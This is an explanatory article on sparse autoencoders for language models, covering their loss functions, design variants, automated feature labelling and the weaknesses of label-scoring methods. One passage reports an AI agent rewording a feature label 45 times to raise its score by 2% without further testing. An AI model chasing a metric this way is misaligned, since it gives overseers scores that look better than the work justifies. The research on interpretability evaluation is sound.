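# Sparse autoencoders for language model features: labelling errors, missing concepts and the cost of training

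## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. The language model's state at any point is a long list of numbers that means little to a reader. The SAE rewrites that list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

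Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use sparse dictionary learning, an idea older than today's language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied it to a transformer (the standard language model design) with one layer and 512 neurons. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. The same year, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-unit SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers call the units *features*, or sometimes latents, and the full set a *dictionary*. The word "feature" can mislead, because it names a unit of the SAE, and whether that unit matches any concept in the language model is in dispute.

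### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a *residual stream*, the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes something from the result and adds its output back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and an SAE learns from these activations. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 both use the residual stream, though others use the output of a single component within a layer.

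The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read and write it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Some other parts of a network do have natural coordinates, their neurons, but these can also be hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

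### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

The case for SAEs starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, with the distance along that direction giving the concept's strength. An activation is then roughly a sum:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites, among other evidence for this view, the well-known result that subtracting the word vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

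*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model with 4,000 dimensions could represent only 4,000 concepts, which seems far too few for everything a language model can write about.

In the smallest case, a single dimension represents two concepts. Suppose +1 stands for French text and −1 for computer code. The reading for French is the activation if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the reading for code is found the same way after flipping the sign. The scheme fails when a token is both, as in a French comment inside a program, because +1 and −1 cancel and the activation is 0, the same as for neither. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the resulting error.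 If each concept occurs independently on 1 token in 100, both occur on 1 token in 10,000, and this reading recovers about 99% of the variation in each. A purely linear reading, without the cut at zero, recovers only half, however rare the concepts are.

Small networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five artificial properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property at strength 1 also reads as about 0.3 on each neighbour. This *interference* is tolerable only while few properties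 are present together.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have much more room for concepts. It is still only an inference that real language models use this room. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Gurnee and colleagues reported signs of superposition in trained language models in 2023 but, as Shi and colleagues point out, did not try to show that the models represented more concepts than they had neurons.

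### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If both hypotheses hold, each activation vector encodes a much longer list of concept strengths, nearly all of them zero. The task is to recover that list from the vector without knowing the concepts' directions in advance. Solving this exactly is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues chose a crude approximation, partly because it can handle billions of activations and partly because a stronger solver might find structure that the language model itself cannot use. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later work repeated it without testing it.

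The approximation has two layers. Take an activation x and a dictionary of m features, where m is much larger than the number of dimensions in x. The *encoder* computes a value for every feature:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, b holds one learned offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation:

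x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and c is a constant. Since most entries of f are zero, the sum has few terms. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following quantity small on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The researcher picks λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers also usually hold every column of D at length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the feature values and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the feature values any sparser. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still gives the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

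In an invented example, the model's activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary has four features that form two opposed pairs. The encoder's rows equal the decoder's directions, every encoder offset is −0.5, c is zero and λ is 1. The activation is (3, 0.4).

| Feature | Direction | Activation along direction | After offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
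| Computer code | (−1, 0) | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Food | (0, 1) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Legal wording | (0, −1) | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |

Only one feature is active, so the decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), which differs from the original by 0.5 in one coordinate and 0.4 in the other. The squared error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 and the penalty is 2.5, so the loss is 2.91.

With the offsets at zero, French comes out at 3 and food at 0.4. The reconstruction is perfect, but the loss is higher, at 3.4, so training favours the version that drops food and understates French by a sixth. The loss is the same whether the 0.4 was noise or a real trace of food that a later layer would have used.

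### How SAE designs enforce sparsity

The original design, *ReLU with an L1 penalty* (L1 is the sum of the feature values), is known to understate feature values, as it did with the French one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off behind this defect. A strongly negative offset removes weak, spurious values but also shrinks the genuine ones, while a milder offset avoids the shrinkage but lets the spurious values through. The next three designs avoid this trade-off by determining which features are active separately from how strong they are.

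*TopK* SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adopted for language models, keep the k largest feature values on each token and set the rest to zero, with no penalty. In the example, with k = 1 and no offsets, the French feature keeps its full value of 3 and the squared error is 0.16. The researcher sets the number of active features directly, but every token gets the same number, regardless of how much there is to describe.

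*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes BatchTopK, a method that ranks feature values across a whole batch of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and k = 32, it keeps the 32,000 largest values, regardless of which tokens they belong to. In the paper's tests, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

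Rajamanoharan's group introduced *JumpReLU* SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay unchanged, while the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their values. With a threshold of 1 and λ still at 1, the example's loss is 0.16 + 1 = 1.16, compared with 2 for keeping both French and food. The count does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, so it gives no useful gradient for ordinary training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope from values close to the threshold.

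*Matryoshka* SAEs change the reconstruction task. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the features and require the first block to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger block that contains it, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The training loss adds the errors together. Early features have to be broadly useful because the smaller blocks must reconstruct the activation without the later features, which can specialise. Nesting can be combined with other SAE designs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use it with JumpReLU in Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, and add a penalty that grows as the number of active features moves further from a chosen target.

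JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, the three selection rules beyond plain ReLU, reconstruct activations similarly well at a given sparsity. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Google's Gemma 2 9B. BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2, a small, old model, while on Gemma 2 2B each did better on some measures.

### Size, sparsity and reconstruction scores

*L0* is the average number of features active on a token. Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 for each of their three dictionaries, which have roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Target L0 values in the Gemma 3 collection range from 10 to 150.

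*Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the guess has an error of 10 and the SAE an error of 2, explained variance is 80%. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 65%. Reconstruction is easier when more features are active, so explained variance means little without L0, the average number of active features per token.

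*Dictionary size*, or width, is the number of features. The researcher chooses it before training, so a dictionary of 34 million features is not evidence that the model has 34 million concepts. A *dead feature* is one that does not activate on any token in a large sample, which was 10 million tokens for Templeton and colleagues; the others are *alive*. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million features alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-feature dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

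### What the training loss leaves out

Even if an SAE does well on all these scores, the labels on its features can be wrong. Another language model usually writes each label after training, based on passages where the feature was active. A feature labelled "French text" might actually respond to accented letters.

The inspector may also want to find a concept, such as deception, that nobody has found in the dictionary. Even if the language model represents the concept well, it may not have a feature of its own, because the SAE may spread it over many features or leave it in the reconstruction error.

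The French feature may have an accurate label and still not affect the model's output, because a feature can describe something that later layers don't use. Researchers can test this by intervening on the feature. For the whole dictionary, they can use a measure such as loss recovered, which tests the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For much the same reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. These range from information being present in an activation to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

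The training loss depends only on the activation, its reconstruction and the feature values. It has no term for labels, no list of concepts to cover, and does not use the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues found this last omission useful because they could then use a feature's effects on the output as an independent check. Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

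Reconstruction error and L0 are only a loose proxy for how much structure a dictionary reveals. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly at the lowest possible L0 but reveal no structure. Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but the mismatch shows up in them too. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of it to the squared error, which allocates capacity by distance in activation space and does not measure whether a given property can still be read from the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues recount a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE gave 593 features to the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, while an SAE also trained on the model's output gave it two. Disrupting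 that direction on every token after the first barely changed the model's output.

This kind of training, which researchers call end-to-end, is still an exception. McDougall and colleagues used it only to finetune a few of their SAEs, adding a loss term that compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. They also write that the field has no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably.

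## How features are given labels and how the labels are scored

A language model called the *explainer* writes each feature's label. Another language model, the *scorer*, tests whether the label predicts the feature's behaviour on passages that the explainer was not given. People check very few labels by hand because a dictionary contains so many features.

### Neuron labelling with GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) devised the procedure before large SAEs existed, for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active, with the neuron's value at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short label. Then GPT-4, given only the label, predicted the neuron's value on every token of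 the test texts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values.

OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, at least partly because of the neurons themselves. When Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in activation space to make them easier to label, the directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because they were adjusted to maximise the same score. Still, the result suggested that better units would get better labels, and Bricken and colleagues applied the labelling and scoring procedure to SAE features later that year.

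### Collecting passages and writing the label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline for labelling SAE features. The pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of web text through the language model, in chunks of 256 tokens, and records every feature's value on every token.

The choice of text determines which features can get a label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% activated at most 200 times in this sample, including 15% that never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

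For each feature, the pipeline then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. It gives them to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens between markers and their strengths listed under each passage. The explainer is prompted to write one short description and may ignore uninformative passages. With passages this short, labelling a million features costs about $200, but a feature that depends on text several paragraphs back will probably get a poor label.

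Researchers also have to choose whether to show the explainer the passages where the feature is strongest or a sample from several strength bands. Paulo and colleagues describe one feature for which the wider sample worked better and another for which it worked worse. The first feature's strongest passages were about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects, and the explainer labelled it accordingly. The wider sample added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting broader label raised the share of correct answers on one test (detection, explained below) from 74% to 93%. The second feature's strongest passages were plainly about food, and the food label scored 89%. From the wider sample, the explainer produced a vague label about prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 54%.

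Labels written from the wider sample did slightly better on average. Labels written only from the passages that activated the feature most strongly were better at excluding passages where it was inactive, but they missed more of its weaker activity. A test that also uses only the strongest passages cannot detect those misses.

Giving the explainer 60 passages instead of 40 did not improve the scores, and labels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human scored about the same as those written by Llama 3.1 70B. Either all three wrote labels about as good as one sentence allows, or the scoring method was too coarse to separate good labels from slightly better ones.

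### Simulation

Paulo and colleagues compare several ways to test a label, of which these four matter most here.

| Score | Scorer's input | Scorer's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Label and passage | A predicted value for every token | Correlation with the true values |
| Detection | Label and passage | Whether the feature is active anywhere in it | Accuracy |
| Fuzzing | Label and passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | Accuracy |
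| Intervention | Text that the model wrote with and without the feature strengthened | Probability of the label after each text | Average rise in log-probability |

Simulation, the method used by Bills and colleagues, can catch a label that leaves out a condition. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". An explainer might miss the condition and write "the name Tom".

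Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", but its label says it fires on every "Tom". On the passage "Hello Tom, see you", the true values might be 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 (counting the comma as a token) and the predictions 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The correlation is 1, since correlation ignores the overall scale. On "Hello Tom, see Tom", the true values are the same but the predictions are 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, and the correlation falls to 0.61. Simulation therefore penalises an over-broad label like this one only if the test text contains a "Tom" that doesn't follow "Hello".

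The usual test sets contain few such cases. Most features are active so rarely that a random sample would contain almost no activity to predict. Researchers therefore mix the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones, which is known as *top-and-random* sampling. The top passages all contain "Hello Tom", and the random ones seldom mention Tom.

Simulation is good at exposing a label that describes the right text but not the tokens that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a label about web addresses with query parameters, which scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation because it did not specify which parts of the address activated the feature. Simulation predicts one token at a time, so scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $18,700, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

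### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the feature from those that do not. For each feature, they test the label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and 100 random non-activating passages.

In detection, the scorer reads unmarked passages, five at a time, and answers yes or no to whether each fits the label. This can expose a label that describes the wrong subject or setting, but not one that is wrong about the token, because the scorer never has to identify the token that activates the feature.

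In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the label. A label can pass this test even if it omits the context in which the feature is active. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. A marked "is" clearly fits this label, but so many English passages contain a linking verb that the label did not help the scorer pick out the passages where the feature was active. A gap of this kind between the two scores shows what the label leaves out.

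Neither test catches the missing "Hello". A random passage is unlikely to contain "Tom", so "the name Tom" separates the two groups perfectly.

The number of marks in a fuzzing test can also reveal the correct answer. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and labels, publishes fuzzing scores. According to its *eleuther_fuzz* page, random tokens are marked in non-activating passages in the same proportion as tokens in activating ones. But Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks for 1,001 stored tests on GPT-2 and found an average of 3.6 in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones. The software marked only the stronger active tokens in activating passages, but counted all active tokens when deciding how many to mark in the others. A rule that was given this number and only counted marks, without using the label or the text, reached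 96.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had done the scoring. Chen did not find that the models had used this shortcut, or that it had changed the ranking of features. Still, a high score on such a test is weak evidence for the label, since a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

Fuzzing scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features after changing one part of the pipeline at a time, and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. When they only reworded the labels, that share was at least 82% for simulation and detection, but about 25% for fuzzing. When they drew a new random set of activating passages, it was near zero for simulation and below 20% for detection. Detection was the most stable score overall, but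 a single feature's detection score still depended heavily on which passages were sampled.

### Intervention scoring

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but not whether it describes what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activity equally well in either case.

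Intervention scoring changes the feature and looks at what the model writes. The explainer first sees which next tokens become more likely when researchers strengthen the feature, and writes a label for that effect. The model then continues each of 30 other prompts twice, by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The scorer reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the label as the ending of a sentence that begins "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The score is

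S = average of [log p(label | text with the feature strengthened) − log p(label | normal text)]

If the label "reputation" has probability 0.02 after the normal text and 0.08 after the other, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4.

A strong enough intervention on almost any feature would have an effect that is easy to name, such as making the model repeat a word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

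The "reputation" example comes from a late-layer feature in Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening this feature made the model write words about reputation, though the passages that activated it had no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6. In that layer, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A feature can therefore have a clear effect on the output even when its label describes its inputs poorly.

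Unlike detection, intervention scoring cannot catch a label that is wrong about what activates the feature. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the label may be wrong or the effect may not appear within eight tokens. Almost all features in early layers, far from the output, scored low.

### Rare features and base rates

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. This gives both groups equal weight, although non-activating passages are far more common in ordinary text.

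A feature might be active on 1 passage in 10,000 and have a label that matches 90% of the activating passages and 5% of all others. The label's balanced accuracy is high, at (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%, but in a million passages of ordinary text it would match 90 of the 100 activating passages and 49,995 others.

| | Label matches | Label does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 |
| Feature inactive | 49,995 | 949,905 |

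The label matches 50,085 passages, and the feature is active on 90 of them, or about 0.2%. This share is the label's *precision*. Its *recall* is the share of activating passages that the label matches, which is 90%. With precision this low, someone who uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature will almost always be wrong about the passages it matches.

Balanced accuracy barely reflects the difference. If the label matched none of the non-activating passages, precision would rise from 0.2% to 100%, but balanced accuracy would rise only from 92.5% to 95%. At least half of the label's matches would be correct only if it matched no more than about 1 in 11,000 non-activating passages. A test with 100 such passages cannot measure a rate that low.

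Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures penalise labels that match too many inputs. They took correct labels and doubled the number of inputs each one matched by adding random inputs. A useful measure should then give a lower score. On units that are rarely active, balanced accuracy barely changed, and top-and-random correlation also failed the test. Ordinary correlation over a uniform sample passed, as did F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

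F1 can also overstate how good a label is when the test set has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The label in the example has an F1 of 92% on such a set but 0.4% in ordinary text. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) therefore also reports F1 scores adjusted for how often each feature is active.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace an encoder with its feature labels. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a component's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token. A language model read each label and predicted whether the feature was active. With 99% accuracy on inactive features, it would wrongly mark more than 300 of them as active on each token. Its measured accuracy on them was about 80%, which implies about 6,500 false positives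 per token. After a correction that set most predictions to zero, the rewritten model performed about as well as one with the component's output deleted.

### Harder test passages

A larger random sample would measure precision better, but Gao and colleagues called precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4 simulations. They instead used simple word patterns as labels, which a program can check. A cheaper remedy is to choose non-activating passages that someone relying on the label would be likely to mistake for activating ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences similar to the activating ones and report that these expose over-broad labels more effectively.

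*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a related test of whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. The test finds the features most often active on the same text as the labelled feature, pairs a passage for the labelled feature with a passage for one of these rivals, and counts how often the scorer picks the labelled feature's passage as the better fit for the label. If two features are both labelled "legal wording", the label may score well on detection for each, but it cannot distinguish them.

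The scorer can also write the test passages itself. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this in one of its four checks and uses natural text or interventions in the others. It Identified a problem with the label "belt" for a feature that was active on the idiom "under someone's belt". The label scored well on natural passages, but new sentences about belts written by a language model did not reliably activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that written passages have the opposite bias, because they never cover everything a feature responds to, so a label that is too narrow can pass.

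### Scoring without labels

Any label-based test can give a low score for several reasons. The feature may have no consistent pattern. If it has one, the explainer may have missed it, or the pattern may be obvious to a reader but hard to put into a sentence. The scorer may also have misapplied a good label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the label to test the feature by itself.

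In the main test, *intruder detection*, the evaluator sees five short passages. Four activate the feature at similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Every passage has marked tokens, but those in the intruder are chosen at random. The evaluator has to pick the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The two researchers picked correctly 64% of the time on 105 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, and 78% of the time for the strongest passages. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven, so most features had a pattern that a person could recognise from four examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features closely followed the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

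If people can spot the intruder in this test but the label fails on fuzzing or detection, the feature has a pattern and the fault lies in the label or the scorer. Human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, so a poor detection score is a particularly unreliable sign that a feature has no clear pattern.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that needs less compute because it replaces the large language model with a small embedding model, which turns passages into vectors so that similar ones lie close together. The embedding model checks whether a feature's activating passages form a cluster. After they trained it for the task, its scores agreed with human judgement about as well as those of a large model doing intruder detection.

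The intruder task needs no label, but its results still depend on the evaluator. Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% on it, where stronger models did much better, so a weak evaluator can make a clear feature look meaningless. Easy intruders are still a problem too. If four passages contain "Hello Tom" and the fifth is unrelated, the fifth stands out whether the feature responds to the name, the greeting or the two together.

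## Why labels are wrong, and how often

A label can be wrong because the explainer missed the feature's pattern or because the feature has no pattern. Better evidence or a better explainer can correct a missed pattern. If there is no pattern, the fault is in the SAE and rewriting the label won't help. Estimates of how often labels are wrong depend heavily on how researchers distinguish these two cases.

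### Labels that fit only the strongest passages

One of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all the passages where it is strongest refer to the bridge, but where it is weaker, the text may be about a similar bridge, another monument or a tourist attraction. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text matched the label at about 1,000 tokens where the feature was active, and the match was close wherever the feature was strongly active.

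The same ratings make the label look much less accurate if every active token counts equally. A 2024 blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that the text at the median active token was rated irrelevant to the bridge. It estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the tokens where the feature is active.

How much this matters depends on the use. If the goal is to make the model talk about the bridge by strengthening the feature, the label needs to hold only at high values. An alarm that goes off whenever a "code error" feature is active needs the label to hold at every value. The alarm could instead use a threshold, but it would then miss some errors that activate the feature only weakly.

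According to one reply to the post, counting tokens overstates the problem because removing a feature's weak values changes the language model's predictions less than removing its strong ones. The reply suggests weighting each token by the feature's value instead. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on five tokens about the bridge and 1 on 95 other tokens. The label fits 5% of the tokens but 34% of the total value (50 out of 145). This still leaves about two thirds of the total unexplained, and the reply acknowledges that the weak values do affect the model's predictions.

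Paulo and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, showing the explainer passages from several strength bands, but it improved labels only slightly on average. A project from late 2025, in which Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels for Gemma 2 2B by hand, suggests why. Weaker activity made up more than 98% of the activity they saw and was much noisier than activity in the top passages, so a label that covers all of it has to be longer or vaguer.

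### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943 described web development instructions. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. The feature responds to code in the programming language Dart, including objects such as Zone and package:flutter. Passages about Dart are often about web development, so the label fitted every activating passage the explainer had seen. Those passages could not show that other web development texts leave the feature inactive.

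*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* compared labels with regular expressions, which are text patterns that a program can check exactly. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%. The rest matched the right text but also, to varying degrees, text they should not have. This was a favourable case because regular expressions capture simple patterns, so labels for more complex patterns may fail more often.

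Labels can also be too narrow. Feature 1 in Parkhamchuk and Payne's dictionary is active on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date". The automatic label was only "so far". It scored 97.5% on detection, while the researchers' fuller label scored 59%.

Ma and colleagues expose over-broad labels by searching for similar sentences that do not activate the feature. They combine this search with an explainer that repeatedly refines candidate labels in a branching tree, and they report that this improves label quality.

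Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how much a similar kind of correction helps. Their system, DAFI, is an agent, a language model that chooses its own tests and tools. It writes a label, then runs two sets of texts through Gemma 2 2B. The first set should activate the feature if the label is right, and the second contains near misses that should not. DAFI revises the label based on the failures, for up to ten rounds. The score combines the share of the first set that activates the feature with the share of near misses that do not, and it is low if either share is low.

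Revision raised this score from 82.1% to 91.4% on 100 features. SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only what activates a feature, reached 78.3%. DAFI receives its score while revising, so part of the gain may come from optimizing for this particular test. Still, a near miss that activates the feature is direct evidence of where the label is wrong, which more activating passages would not provide.

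### Missed spelling and missed context

Feature 36 in Parkhamchuk and Payne's dictionary is active on tokens that end in "u", but the automatic label described it as a detector of short substrings. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the mistake to language models' difficulty in spotting letter patterns from a few examples, which is unsurprising because these models receive text as tokens, not letters. The label for feature 6 named the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television.

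Labels can also omit context. *SAEExplainer* describes feature 31936, whose label refers to third-person singular verbs, but which is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits the activating passages because "Hates" is such a verb, but other sentences with third-person singular verbs did not activate the feature. The explainer had generalised from one word to its grammatical class and left out the film titles.

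*SAEExplainer* addresses both this error and the Dart one by training the explainer with feedback from the features. Its labels for these two features named the exact triggers, and new text written from the Dart label strongly activated the Dart feature.

More abstract labels carry a similar risk, because an abstract property rarely occurs without simpler cues. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines features that seem to respond to reasoning. It concludes that SAEs can favour simple cues that tend to accompany reasoning, and that a label like "reasoning" needs tests designed to refute it. In a small trial, strengthening such features barely changed the model's benchmark results.

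### Several meanings in one feature

The usual pipeline produces one short description per feature, which forces a choice if a feature has several unrelated meanings. Feature 7 in Parkhamchuk and Payne's dictionary may be such a case. The researchers described it as active on grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This description held up in their tests by hand but scored below chance on both detection and fuzzing. An agent they built suggested several meanings instead and tested four theories over five rounds. It then reworded its label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without further testing. Neither attempt settled whether the feature has one odd meaning or several.

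Ma and colleagues propose a structured label made of separate components instead of a single sentence. The label can then include both meanings of a feature that has two, and a test can in principle reject one without discarding the other. They also report better labels with this format. The feature itself still has both meanings, so someone who uses it to detect one will still get false alarms from the other.

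### Labels that describe the input when the role is in the output

Some features are easier to understand from what they make the model write next than from the text that activates them. Feature 11 in Parkhamchuk and Payne's dictionary predicts a next token related to applications, but its automatic label described patterns in the input.

Sometimes a label needs to describe both the text that activates a feature and the words the feature makes more likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and that makes words about war more likely. Either "business" or "war" would be misleading as a label on its own, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

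Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways to label the output end:

- *VocabProj* uses only the model's weights. It takes the feature's direction, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies the result by the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- *TokenChange* runs the model on 32 short random prompts, with and without the feature held at a high value. The explainer sees the tokens whose scores changed most.

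To test a label against the output, a judge read three sets of text, each written with a different feature strengthened, and chose the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Output-based labels beat ordinary labels on this test but lost to them on a test of what activates the feature, by margins that reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels based on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. On Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

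The input test was lenient, though, because a label passed if sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than neutral sentences did. The Dart label would still have failed, but many overly broad labels would pass.

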